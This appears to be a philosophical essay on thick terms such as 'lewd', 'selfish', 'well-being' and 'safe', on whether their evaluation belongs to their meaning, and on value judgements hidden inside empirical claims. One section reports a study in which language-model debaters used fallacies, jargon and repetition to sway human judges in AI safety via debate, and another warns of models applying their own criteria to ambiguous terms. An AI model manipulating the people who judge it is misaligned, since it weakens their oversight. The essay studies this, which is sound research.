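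Dan is in the anthropologist's position, except that he learned the word as a child. He can predict what the congregation would call lewd about as well as Carol can. He can also say whether the dance was bad, and he thinks it wasn't. But he has trouble answering the council's question. If he takes Eklund's view and says that the dance was lewd but not bad, the festival loses its grant because of a judge who thinks the dancer did nothing wrong. If he says that the dance wasn't lewd because nothing is, Bob wins without having to say anything about the dance, and would have won whatever the dancer had done. Dan might refuse to answer, as Wilde did, but then the council has no verdict. So two judges who shared all of Dan's values and agreed about everything in the video could still give opposite answers.

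Erin can compare the dance with the rulings on her list. Most of them concern people who took off their clothes in public, so she will probably get this case right. If she does, her answer on a form with boxes for "lewd" and "not lewd" would be the same as Carol's. But she will probably misjudge a play in which guards strip their prisoners naked, which Carol would find harrowing but not lewd. She may also fail to recognize that a comedian is being lewd when he keeps his coat on but leers at the front row for an hour. She can report what members of the congregation said if somebody asks them, but she can't work out for herself what they would say about something new.

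### How the choice of judge affects the answer

The council could reasonably insist on a judge who understands the word, which rules out Erin, but this gives it no reason to prefer either Carol or Dan. Requiring judges to be willing to use the word "lewd" would exclude many people who see nothing wrong with the dance, though the rule may sound like another test of competence. Barring judges who find sexual displays shameful would exclude the people who use the word as Alice does.

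Suppose that, after hearing the debate, 90% of people with Carol's outlook would call the dance lewd, and 20% of people with Dan's outlook would too, because they use the word as Eklund does. Everyone in the congregation shares Carol's outlook, as do 60% of the town and 10% of the festival audience. The rest share Dan's. The council picks its judges at random from one of these three groups.

| Judges come from | Chance that one judge says "lewd" | Chance that most of three judges say "lewd" |
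|---|---|---|
| The congregation | 90% | 97% |
| The whole town | 62% | 68% |
| The festival audience | 27% | 18% |

The video and the arguments are the same in every row. Moving from one judge to three doesn't solve the problem, because the verdict then depends less on one person's quirks but more on which group the council picked. The gap between the congregation and the audience grows from 63 percentage points to 79. When the question was whether 15 is prime, any judge who could divide could judge it, whichever group she came from.

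Drawing judges from the whole town may be right if the town's taxes fund the grant, since taxpayers may deserve a say in how the council spends the money. But that doesn't show that the town is better than the congregation at telling what is lewd, however neutral the choice may seem. If the council moved the festival to a neighbouring town with different views, the same dance might get a different verdict even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

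Alice could try to avoid the problem by changing her claim to "members of Carol's congregation would call this dance lewd". This is an empirical claim, and even Erin could settle it by showing the members the video and asking them. It also passes the outsider test, and Dan can agree to it without condemning anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a speaker reports that Pam called Madonna's show lewd and adds that he doesn't think the show is bad in any way for being sexually explicit.

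The claim that a community calls the dance lewd is different from the claim that the dance was lewd. Suppose the congregation once called breastfeeding in the square lewd, and one of its members now says, "We all called it lewd, but it never was." If "lewd" meant "what we call lewd", she would be contradicting herself, but she is only admitting a mistake. A claim about what a community calls lewd also has to name the community. The congregation might call the dance lewd while the festival audience did not, and Alice and Bob could each prove a claim about one group without disagreeing about anything. The council would then know what both groups say but would still have to decide whether either answer was a reason to withhold the grant.

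## Selfish, and whether the evaluation belongs to the word's meaning

Nina takes a job abroad at twice her old salary. Her father has had a stroke, and her brother now looks after him alone. Alice says it was selfish of Nina to go. Bob says it wasn't, because she sends home enough money to pay a weekday carer. Both talk as if being selfish is bad. A judge who sees nothing bad in putting oneself first still has to pick one of them. Whether she can truthfully say that Nina was selfish, that Nina wasn't, or neither depends on how the criticism is attached to the word.

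One test is whether a speaker can take the criticism back. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says that taking the last piece of cake is selfish, then adds that she doesn't mean to imply that it's bad in any way. Most people think this sounds wrong. It could be a contradiction, like "Tom is a bachelor, but he's married", or merely odd, like "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". Nobody could sensibly say the second sentence, but it may well be true, because the rain doesn't depend on what the speaker believes.

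### Four accounts of the criticism

The semantic view, the most widely accepted, holds that the criticism is part of what Alice says. "Nina was selfish" is true only if Nina put herself first and this was bad in some way, just as "Tom is a bachelor" is true only if Tom is unmarried. The sentence about the cake is then a contradiction. Inseparabilists and many separabilists, including Elstein and Hurka, hold this view.

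Other philosophers think that Alice presupposes the criticism. Someone who says "Nina regrets leaving" takes it for granted that Nina left. Similarly, Alice would take it for granted that selfish acts are bad and state only that Nina's act was selfish. However, people usually avoid presupposing things they know their listeners reject. It would be strange to tell a man that Nina regrets leaving if he thinks she never left. But Alice can tell a man who admires selfishness that Nina was selfish, and he will learn something about Nina. Defenders of this account may be able to explain the difference, since linguists disagree about how presupposition works.

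A third possibility is that Alice implies the criticism without saying it, which the philosopher Paul Grice called an implicature. Some implicatures come from convention. "Shaq is tall but agile" is true in the same circumstances as "Shaq is tall and agile", but anyone who knows the word "but" will gather that the speaker finds the combination surprising. If "selfish" worked like this, we would expect it to have a neutral counterpart, as "but" has "and". "Self-interested" won't do, because brushing one's teeth is self-interested but not selfish. Other implicatures come from the conversation. If someone asks Nina whether she is coming to a party and she says "I have to work", he will conclude that she isn't coming, because otherwise her reply would be irrelevant. On this version, Alice says only that Nina put herself first, and her listeners infer that Alice disapproves.

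On Väyrynen's not-at-issue view, the criticism normally stays in the background. Someone who calls a speech unhinged is usually making a point about the speech, not arguing that unhinged speeches are bad. Listeners assume the disapproval because everyone knows that people who use such words mostly disapprove of what the words describe. The disapproval comes from this shared knowledge and isn't part of the word's meaning. Unlike a presupposition, it doesn't have to be acceptable to the listener for the remark to be appropriate, and a listener can bring it into the open by questioning it.

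### Testing the accounts on sentences

Linguists have tests for telling these possibilities apart. A speaker who adds "not", "if" or "might" to a sentence, or turns it into a question, no longer asserts what the original sentence meant. For example, someone who says "Tom isn't a bachelor" hasn't said that Tom is unmarried. If the semantic view is right, the criticism should disappear from "Nina wasn't selfish", "Was Nina selfish?" and "If Nina was selfish, so was her brother". But someone who sees nothing bad in putting oneself first will be reluctant to use any of these sentences, just as she is reluctant to say that Nina was selfish, which suggests that the criticism survives. Philosophers usually illustrate the point with "chaste", because many people reject the values behind it, but almost any thick term seems to behave the same way.

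The other test is whether a speaker can use the word and cancel the criticism. Cancelling it directly sounds wrong, as the cake example shows. But some people accept indirect cancellations, such as "Whether or not there's anything wrong with it, Nina's choice can truthfully be described as selfish". A football coach might tell a striker who always passes that he needs to be more selfish in front of goal. A defender of the semantic view can reply that the coach is not using the word literally, or that he means something by it that the word itself doesn't mean. Intuitions about such sentences are not very firm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges that they may not be widely shared.

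| Source of the criticism | Survives "not", "if" and questions? | Can a speaker cancel it directly? | Can a speaker set it aside indirectly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of what is said | No | No | No |
| Presupposition | Yes | No | Perhaps, if it comes from the conversation and not from the word |
| Implicature by convention | Yes | No | No |
| Implicature from conversation | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
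| Normally in the background | Yes | No | Yes |
| *What people report about thick terms* | *Yes* | *No* | *Sometimes* |

Väyrynen's view fits the last row best, as expected, since he designed it to explain this evidence. But defenders of the semantic view have replies.

Brent Kyle explains the reluctance without supposing that the criticism survives. Saying that a man isn't happy usually suggests that he is unhappy, although he might be neither. Similarly, "Nina wasn't selfish" may suggest that Nina was unselfish, which sounds like praise. A person who rejects the values behind "selfish" wouldn't want to suggest that either. The question and the "if" sentence need a different explanation. If selfish acts have to be bad, someone who sees nothing bad in putting oneself first must think that no act is selfish. She won't ask whether Nina was selfish, because asking would suggest that she thought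 it possible.

Kyle therefore needs two explanations, while his opponents need only one. Väyrynen appeals to Grice's Razor, the principle that we shouldn't build something into a word's meaning if general facts about conversation already explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this advantage depends on every kind of sentence conveying the same criticism. If "Nina wasn't selfish" conveys something different from "Was Nina selfish?", Väyrynen may need more than one explanation too.

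Eklund suggests that a thick term may convey two evaluations. When Alice calls Nina's act selfish, she says that it was bad in some way, and her choice of word also shows that she approves of judging people by how they balance their own interests against other people's. Only this approval remains in "Nina wasn't selfish", so the criticism of Nina could still be part of the word's meaning. This explains the reluctance, but not the indirect sentences, in which the speaker sets aside the criticism itself. Eklund also discusses whether some thick terms have inconsistent meanings. "Chaste" might entail that a person is good in some way even though it applies to people who aren't. He argues that this proposal is less desperate than it sounds, because other words plausibly have inconsistent meanings too.

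### Asking speakers whether it is a contradiction

Philosophers had judged such sentences by their own intuitions until Willemsen and Reuter (2020), in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, asked 205 people to rate them. For a larger study, *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) recruited 868 English speakers online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training round on what "contradict" means. Participants read sentences in which a speaker called Sally said something and then took back part of what it conveyed, and they rated how far she contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

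Each participant saw only one kind of sentence. Some read sentences such as "Amy is selfish, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". For comparison, others read clear contradictions, such as calling something a couch while denying that it is furniture, and others read harmless cancellations, such as saying that Zoe ate some of the cookies but not meaning that she left any. The study used six negative thick terms, including "selfish", and six positive ones, such as "generous" and "honest".

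| What the speaker takes back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Part of the word's meaning (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| Criticism of someone's behaviour | 7.29 |
| Criticism of someone's character | 7.21 |
| Praise of someone's character | 6.22 |
| Praise of someone's behaviour | 5.98 |
| A general implicature ("some" suggests "not all") | 3.04 |
| An implicature of a particular conversation | 2.70 |

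These ratings are strong evidence against the idea that the criticism in "selfish" is a conversational implicature. People found taking back the criticism about as contradictory as denying that a couch is furniture. The average ratings across all twelve thick terms were slightly but significantly lower than those for the clear contradictions, so the semantic view's prediction also failed, though by much less. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that their results favour the semantic view.

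The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects this conclusion because the experiment tested only direct cancellation. Direct cancellation should also sound bad if the criticism is a presupposition, a conventional implicature or something normally in the background. To tell these accounts apart, researchers would have to test indirect sentences like "Whether or not there's anything wrong with it, Amy's behaviour was selfish". Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge that a presupposition or a conventional implicature would be hard to cancel. They left out words about religion and sexual morality to avoid evaluations that many people don't share. This made the test cleaner, but it excluded words like "chaste", for which the case against the semantic view is clearest.

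The theories gave no reason to expect a difference between praise and criticism, since philosophers had treated positive and negative thick terms alike. In the 2021 study, every negative term received a higher rating than the positive term paired with it. One explanation is that people can easily think of someone who is too honest, or honest for the wrong reasons, but rarely of someone who is cruel for the right reasons. But this explanation works better for single acts than for character, and the difference appeared in both. The negative words don't seem to be simply stronger, either. In a follow-up to the 2020 study, 399 people judged the positive terms to be more strongly positive than the negative terms were negative.

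The 2020 paper attributes the difference to social norms. Calling Amy selfish can damage her reputation, so people may be less willing to let Sally take it back than if she had called Amy generous. If so, the high ratings for "selfish" may partly reflect a reluctance to let people retract insults, which makes them weaker evidence of what the word means. *Evaluative Deflation Social Expectations and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) reports three further experiments on this difference and argues that it challenges the assumption that positive and negative moral language work alike.

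Collections of real text offer another kind of evidence. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen found that "truly" and "really" often draw attention to the evaluation in an adjective. They used the frequency of such modifiers to distinguish evaluative adjectives like "courageous" and "awful" from descriptive ones like "narrow", and from ones like "sunny", which describe something that people happen to like. This may help researchers identify thick terms without relying on their own intuitions. But if everyone uses "selfish" to criticise people, the texts will look much the same whether the criticism is part of the word's meaning or a universal habit.

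### Moral judgement and the word "morally" in language models

Researchers can look inside a language model for a difference between judging an act and reacting to evaluative wording. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for this difference in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at a playground. The models completed each phrase with a word like "right" or "wrong", sometimes after "is morally" and sometimes after "is" alone. Some pairs concerned morality, others concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and a third group involved no judgement of anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know what the study expected checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

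The researchers then looked for which attention heads affected the answer. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers copied a head's output from the run with the better phrase into the run with the worse one and measured how far the answer moved. In each model, the ten heads they had identified as moral were about as involved in judgements about manners or prudence as in moral ones. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs about conduct, was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Removing these heads weakened the models' moral preferences by about a fifth, with or without the word.

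Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features, gave a different result. The features that had seemed to track moral content mostly tracked the word "morally". They responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a phrase about a moral matter, and hardly responded to a moral phrase without that word. A researcher who had tested only sentences ending in "morally" could easily have concluded that the features detected wrongdoing.

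The study doesn't settle how models treat "selfish". Liga and colleagues varied the word that asked for a judgement, and didn't compare thick terms with neutral descriptions of the same acts. They read the models' answers mostly from evaluative words. When the models instead had to choose between two labelled options, only about half of them were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets tried. The autoencoders also captured little of what changed between the two phrases in a pair. One could test the accounts of "selfish" by checking whether the evaluative heads respond differently to "Nina wasn't selfish" and "Nina didn't put herself first". Even then, the result would only show how a model processes the word, and the model could have learned a habit of English speakers just as well as a rule of meaning.

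### Loaded wording and debate judges

If "selfish" conveys criticism without making it the main point, a debate judge may accept the criticism without considering it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether other kinds of rhetoric influence human judges. They had language models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some versions, one debater kept returning to an early point, used a logical fallacy, described ordinary facts in jargon or spoke at greater length. This debater sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

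The rhetoric moved judgements towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had also selected the debates for their potential to persuade, keeping a manipulated version only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

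Loaded wording came up only under begging the question, one of seven fallacies that the models could use, and was not itself one of the four techniques. The instructions for that fallacy described building the disputed conclusion into a loaded description, as when a prosecutor argues that a "dishonest explanation" proves an intention to mislead. The study gives no separate estimate for begging the question, so it doesn't show how much a judge's verdict changes when a debater says "selfish" instead of "put herself first".

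The design would also miss much of the word's effect in the debate about Nina. Liu and colleagues gave the rhetoric to one side to see whether that side gained, but "selfish" is in the question and both debaters use it. If the word makes the judge think worse of Nina, this may not help either debater to win. The effect would show only in what the judge thought of her afterwards, which the experiment didn't measure. A judge's best defence may be to notice such language. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But this doesn't show that noticing the rhetoric changed their minds, since people who already doubted an argument may have been more likely to see what was wrong with it.

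### Arguing about the criticism separately

The judge who sees nothing bad in putting oneself first still has to decide whether Nina was selfish. On the semantic view, she should say that Nina wasn't, just as Dan could say that the dance wasn't lewd because nothing is. If "selfish" presupposes that selfish acts are bad, the question may have no true answer, as when someone asks whether Nina regrets a journey she never made. On Väyrynen's view, the judge can call Nina selfish and deny that this counts against her.

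This makes Väyrynen's view the most favourable to splitting among those that fit the linguistic tests reasonably well. Alice can claim that Nina's choice was selfish, and that it was bad of her to be selfish in this way. Bob can accept the first claim and attack the second, perhaps by arguing that people in their twenties should be free to build a career whatever their parents need. But if the only question is "Was Nina selfish?", Bob concedes the only point the judge will rule on when he accepts the first claim. It would be better to ask both whether Nina was selfish and whether it was bad of her. The judge should also publish the two answers together, because on Väyrynen's view people take the criticism for granted unless someone challenges it, so they would naturally read a "yes" on its own as a criticism of Nina.

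His view still doesn't supply a descriptive equivalent. Separating the criticism into its own claim leaves another claim that still contains the word "selfish", and the judge has to know which acts that word covers. Being selfish involves giving oneself some priority over others, but context largely determines which acts count. Someone who helps herself when she could have helped two other people just as much may not be selfish, but she may well be if she could have helped seven. Which interest is relevant also matters, since Nina is generous with her money but gives her brother none of her time.

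Väyrynen's comparison with "painful" applies here too. How painful an illness is depends on how bad the pain is and how long it lasts, and the meaning of "painful" doesn't determine how to combine the two. If "selfish" is like this, Alice could use the word in a leaf, but she couldn't replace it with a description that the judge could check against Nina's bank statements and her brother's diary.

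The leaf might not be free of value judgements. Väyrynen's view concerns the overall criticism of an act, and it allows a word's meaning to contain a narrower evaluation, like the judgement that a goal is worthwhile in Elstein and Hurka's analysis of courage. Suppose "selfish" applies only to people who put a smaller good for themselves ahead of a greater good for someone else. The judge would then have to compare the value of Nina's career with that of her brother's free time to decide whether Nina was selfish, even if everyone agreed to set aside whether being selfish is bad.

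## Well-being, and value judgements inside empirical findings

Bob might defend Nina's move as good for her because her salary doubled and higher income raises well-being. Researchers have tested that last claim with very large surveys, but their answer depends partly on what they count as well-being. A judge could reasonably expect a large survey to settle the claim, because it contains no word like "selfish" or "cruel" and economists and psychologists often publish claims like it.

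### What happens above $75,000

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey of US residents from 2008 and 2009. To measure life evaluation, interviewers asked people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and to say where they stood. To measure emotional well-being, they asked yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether the person had felt a lot of enjoyment, worry or stress.

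Up to an income of roughly $75,000 a year, richer people generally did better on both kinds of measure. Above that, only the ladder scores kept rising. Scores were 0.23 of a step higher in households with $90,000 to $120,000 than in those with $60,000 to $90,000, and higher by the same amount again in households with more than $120,000. The top two groups did not differ significantly in positive feelings, sadness and worry, or stress.

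Suppose Nina's salary rose from $100,000 to $200,000. On these figures, people who earn $200,000 rate their lives more highly than people who earn $100,000, but their days feel no better. Whether they have greater well-being depends on whether well-being is how people rate their lives or how their days feel. The figures also don't show how the raise affected Nina, because the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a change in income.

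The choice of measure makes a larger difference elsewhere in the same data. Kahneman and Deaton compared the differences in well-being associated with several circumstances to the gap in well-being between people with incomes above and below $4,000 a month, two groups whose incomes differed about fourfold.

| Circumstance | Effect on positive feelings, as a multiple of the income gap | Effect on ladder score, as a multiple of the income gap |
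|---|---|---|
| Headache yesterday | 4.45 (worse) | 0.78 (worse) |
| Spent yesterday alone | 7.13 (worse) | 0.75 (worse) |
| College degree | 0.03 (better) | 0.48 (better) |

If well-being means feeling good from day to day, a headache matters far more than a fourfold difference in income, and a degree hardly matters. But income matters more than a headache if well-being means placing one's life high on the ladder. Part of this contrast may come from timing, since the questions about headaches, company and feelings all covered the same day.

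### The average and the least happy

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, reported that daily feelings don't level off as income rises. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The data came from 33,391 employed US adults, whose phones prompted them several times a day to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". They gave more than 1.7 million answers.

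Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found both patterns in these answers. Average happiness was higher by about the same amount for each doubling of income, even far above $100,000. But at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope against log income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to a statistically insignificant 0.34 above it. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. All these effects are small. Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000.

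The 2010 study missed the rise among happier people because its questions were too easy to answer "yes" to. People with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, which left little room for contented and delighted people to score differently. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test, which can detect confusion but can't show who is cleverest because most healthy people get full marks. They think the 2010 scale likewise measured unhappiness rather than happiness.

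This removes much of the original conflict, since average feelings and ladder scores both rise with income. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which covers 33 European countries, also links economic development to both. But *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American and German surveys that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

The reanalysis also raises the question of whose happiness matters most. Above $100,000, higher income goes with greater happiness on average but not among the least happy. Someone who puts relieving misery first could accept every figure and still deny that higher incomes above that level go with an improvement in the well-being that matters most. Kahneman and Deaton had already noted that not everyone would accept making happy people happier as a policy aim, but that fewer would object to reducing suffering.

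### Mixed claims

The philosopher Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls claims like Bob's mixed. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. Prudential judgements are about what is good for a person. An accountant can work out Nina's income without making one, but measuring her well-being requires some view of what it is for her life to go well.

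Psychologists mostly choose among three such views: well-being is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. A researcher may never think about the choice. If she uses a satisfaction questionnaire because everyone in her laboratory does, she relies on a judgement that the founders of her field made.

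Values also enter science by influencing which subjects researchers study and how much evidence people demand before acting on a suspicion that, say, a drug causes heart attacks. Alexandrova points out that "long commutes reduce well-being" would still be a mixed claim even if someone removed all these influences.

How researchers define well-being limits what they can find. If they use a satisfaction questionnaire, they can't find that life is going well for a man who complains about everything. If they count only pleasant feelings, they can't find that a tortured artist is living well, however warmly she endorses her life. But the definition doesn't determine the result. Choosing the ladder as a measure did not guarantee that richer people would place themselves higher on it.

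### Putnam and Sen on welfare economics

Putnam argues that welfare economists tried to avoid value judgements and were left with very little to say. Earlier economists had reasoned that a pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so moving a pound from the rich to the poor raises total welfare. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that comparing two people's satisfactions was not a factual matter. They turned instead to the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. Putnam remarks that the defeat of Nazi Germany does not count as an improvement by this criterion, because it left Hitler worse off. He adds that adopting the criterion is itself a value judgement if the reason for it is that everyone's satisfaction matters equally.

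Putnam's alternative comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who assesses how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning the things they have reason to value and are able to do or be. In one of Sen's examples, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. To report on capabilities, economists need terms such as "well-nourished", "premature death" and "self-respect". Putnam holds that these terms, like "cruel", entangle fact and value, so an economist who gave them up could no longer describe the subject of welfare economics.

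A separabilist could answer that an economist can replace "premature death" with "death before 65" and "well-nourished" with a range of body weights and blood test results. Each replacement would lose something, but the results would be plain measurements. The economist would still need values to choose which measurements to use. People are able to do countless things, and she has to decide that being able to eat belongs in a report on poverty and being able to choose among forty brands of toothpaste doesn't. So Putnam has a strong case that welfare economics needs value judgements somewhere, but a weaker case that every finding in it must contain an evaluative word.

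### Naming the measure and leaving the values to others

Many scientists would say that choosing what matters isn't their job. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova describes meeting researchers who say they study how people's experiences relate to things like personality and income, and that it isn't up to them to work out what true well-being is. In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave this attitude a theoretical basis by distinguishing appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether something lives up to it, from estimating, which means judging how far something has the features the ideal requires. He thought scientists should only estimate. Bob's claim would then become "If well-being is one's place on the ladder, people with higher incomes have more of it", which someone with a different view of well-being can accept.

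For a debate, this is real progress. Bob gets a leaf that the judge can check in the survey data, and it passes the outsider test. But the question was about well-being, so he needs at least three leaves:

1. People with higher incomes place themselves higher on the ladder.
2. They do so because of their income, and not because of something that tends to accompany it, such as education.
3. People who place themselves higher on the ladder have greater well-being.

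More research could help with the second leaf. The third contains the value judgement. If Bob leaves it out, the judge has to make that judgement herself when she combines the answers, as she did in the debate about solitary confinement. Once it is in the tree, Alice can challenge it. She might describe a woman who has never been allowed to work or travel and who puts herself on step 8 because she can't picture a life much better than her own. Sen has long argued that deprived people may learn to be content with little, which makes their contentment poor evidence that they are well off.

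Alexandrova thinks the conditional form postpones the choice, since somebody must decide which definitions to put after the "if". Researchers could use whatever the community calls well-being, but members of one community disagree. They could test every definition, but there are too many, including knowledge of God and a meditative state, and picking the plausible ones takes a value judgement. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but she objects that such choices also come up later in the research. Someone who defines children's well-being partly by "healthy" parental involvement has to decide what is healthy. Someone who studies divorce has to decide whether to follow people for months or for years, which depends on whether divorce is only a loss or also a chance to grow.

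She also objects that a strict division of labour wastes scientists' factual knowledge, which can make them better judges of value. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to think attachment was crucial to a child's well-being because they had seen what happened to orphans in institutions.

This is a good reason not to bar scientists from value questions, but it isn't a reason to avoid giving those questions their own leaves. Alice can still call a developmental psychologist to give evidence on whether attachment is part of a child's well-being. Recurring choices are a bigger problem for a debate. If a study depends on twenty small decisions about what is healthy or authentic, a complete tree needs a leaf for each, and the debaters may not have noticed them all.

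### Testing the value judgement in public

Alexandrova worries about two dangers in particular. The first is that scientists may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, eminent economists propose to measure a nation's well-being by its balance of good and bad feelings alone, but citizens might think that trust, kindness and justice count too. The second is that scientists may not notice they have taken a view at all. She recalls a UK Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

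She would keep the values but put them through a public procedure. On her account, a mixed claim can be objective if its value judgements have been under the right kind of social control, so that a community has reason to trust them. She proposes three rules for researchers: uncover the value judgements in their methods and measures, check whether those judgements survive disagreement, and consult the people concerned.

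The second rule could save Bob a lot of argument. In the 2010 data, people with low incomes did worse than people with higher incomes on the ladder and on every measure of feeling. In the 2023 reanalysis, happiness rose with income below $100,000 both on average and among the least happy. So if Bob claims only that poorer people would have greater well-being with more money, the judge doesn't have to choose between feelings and life evaluation, or between the average person and the unhappiest, though she may still doubt that money is the cause. She would have to make those choices if he claimed the same about people with incomes of $150,000. The check covers only measures that somebody has used, so it wouldn't help a judge who believes that well-being is closeness to God.

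Consultation is harder to turn into a test. Somebody has to decide whom to consult, and that decision may affect the answer, as with the festival council's choice of judges. The people consulted may also disagree, or agree on something mistaken. Alexandrova claims only that the procedure warrants trust in the value judgements, at least from the community that had control over them, not that it guarantees their truth.

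### Intelligence as a benchmark score

AI researchers make similar choices when they rank models. A benchmark is a set of test tasks and a method for scoring performance on them. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that intelligence, understood as something one can have more or less of, is a thick concept. Calling someone intelligent both praises her and describes what she can do. They think benchmarks inherit a problem that IQ tests have always had, because somebody must decide which abilities matter enough to include.

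Suppose one model scores 90 on mathematics and 60 on medical advice, while another scores 70 and 76. With equal weights, the first model has the higher average, 75 to 73. If medical advice counts double, the second has the higher average, 74 to 70. The test results are the same in both rankings, and further testing will not show which weights are right.

Some psychologists have tried to escape the choice with a technical definition. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a statistical estimate of the hidden factor behind this, known as *g*. If intelligence is *g*, the data seem to set its boundaries. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability, not narrower ones such as working memory, and that researchers have long worried that it may vary with the set of tests. They also point out that psychologists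 defend IQ tests partly by showing that scores predict outcomes people consider important. Even if all this is true, *g* may still be a real quantity. But moving from "this model has a higher *g*" to "this model is more intelligent" would then be like moving from the ladder score to well-being.

### Evaluation presented as description

A number can make a value judgement harder to see. A man who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 92 kilograms has a body mass index of just over 30, which the World Health Organization classes as obesity. *‘Just The Facts’* argues that "obesity" also carries a judgement of personal failure, and that doctors often assume, without evidence, that patients they call obese eat badly and don't exercise, which leads to wrong diagnoses. The paper calls this descriptive masquerade, in which a thick concept passes for plain description, so people absorb its evaluation without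 examining it. Because the description is accurate, anyone who objects to the word seems to be objecting to the measurement.

The paper applies the idea to concepts whose evaluation doesn't fit what they describe. For example, a high body mass index doesn't warrant contempt. Hardly anyone doubts that well-being is good, so the risk with "well-being" is instead that a reader takes a finding about ladder scores as a finding about what is good for people. In a debate, Alice can guard against both problems by asking Bob to state the leaf with the number instead of the word. If he can't reach his conclusion from "body mass index over 30", his argument depended partly on the word's value judgement.

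Using a language model can hide the choice of definition more thoroughly, because nobody need have written the definition down. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model applies only one, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about its meaning. In 2023 an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having people review each book. One risk the paper lists is "normative smuggling", in which a model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral. Employers who describe the candidates they want in broad terms and get back a ranked shortlist may never learn what the model counted as "qualified".

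People and institutions also settle the meaning of ambiguous words, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. They think models are a special case because so many people question the same few systems, tend to treat the reply as final, and can't appeal it as they could a court's reading of a statute. Their paper is a conceptual analysis that draws its examples from other work, so it doesn't measure how often models do this or how much harm it does.

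A language model judging Bob's debate could answer "yes, higher income raises well-being" after counting only the ladder scores as evidence of well-being, and Alice would not know that she had lost because of a definition. If the judge had to rule separately on Bob's third leaf, she would at least see where to object. This wouldn't help if the model also took "well-being" in that leaf to mean "life satisfaction", because the leaf would then seem almost too obvious to dispute.

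## Safe, and the step from measured risk to acceptable risk

Value judgements in research on well-being are often hidden, but safety standards include one in the definition of safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people drafting standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". On this definition, the claim "this AI model is safe to release" combines a claim about how much risk the release would create with a judgement that this much risk is tolerable.

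### Measuring a risk and accepting it

William Lowrance made the same distinction in *Of acceptable risk* (1976). He argued that scientists can measure or estimate a risk but can't measure safety, because to call something safe is to judge that its risks are acceptable. A toxicologist might estimate that a dye used to redden sausages will cause two cancers a year. Deciding whether the redder color is worth those cancers is outside toxicology, and Lowrance thought the public or its representatives should do it.

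ISO/IEC defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Taken literally, this makes whether a risk is tolerable a matter of fact too. A pollster could find out which risks people accept while disagreeing with their values, so the definition would pass the outsider test. But it has the same fault as defining "lewd" as "what we call lewd". Someone can sensibly say that people once accepted the risk to boys who climbed inside chimneys to sweep them, but that the work was never safe.

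The guide also allows committees to set the tolerable level by looking for the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, which a poll of opinion can't find. The entry *safety* (2023) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, defines the safety of electrical storage systems in nearly the same words as the guide and adds that what is not tolerable "should be defined case by case".

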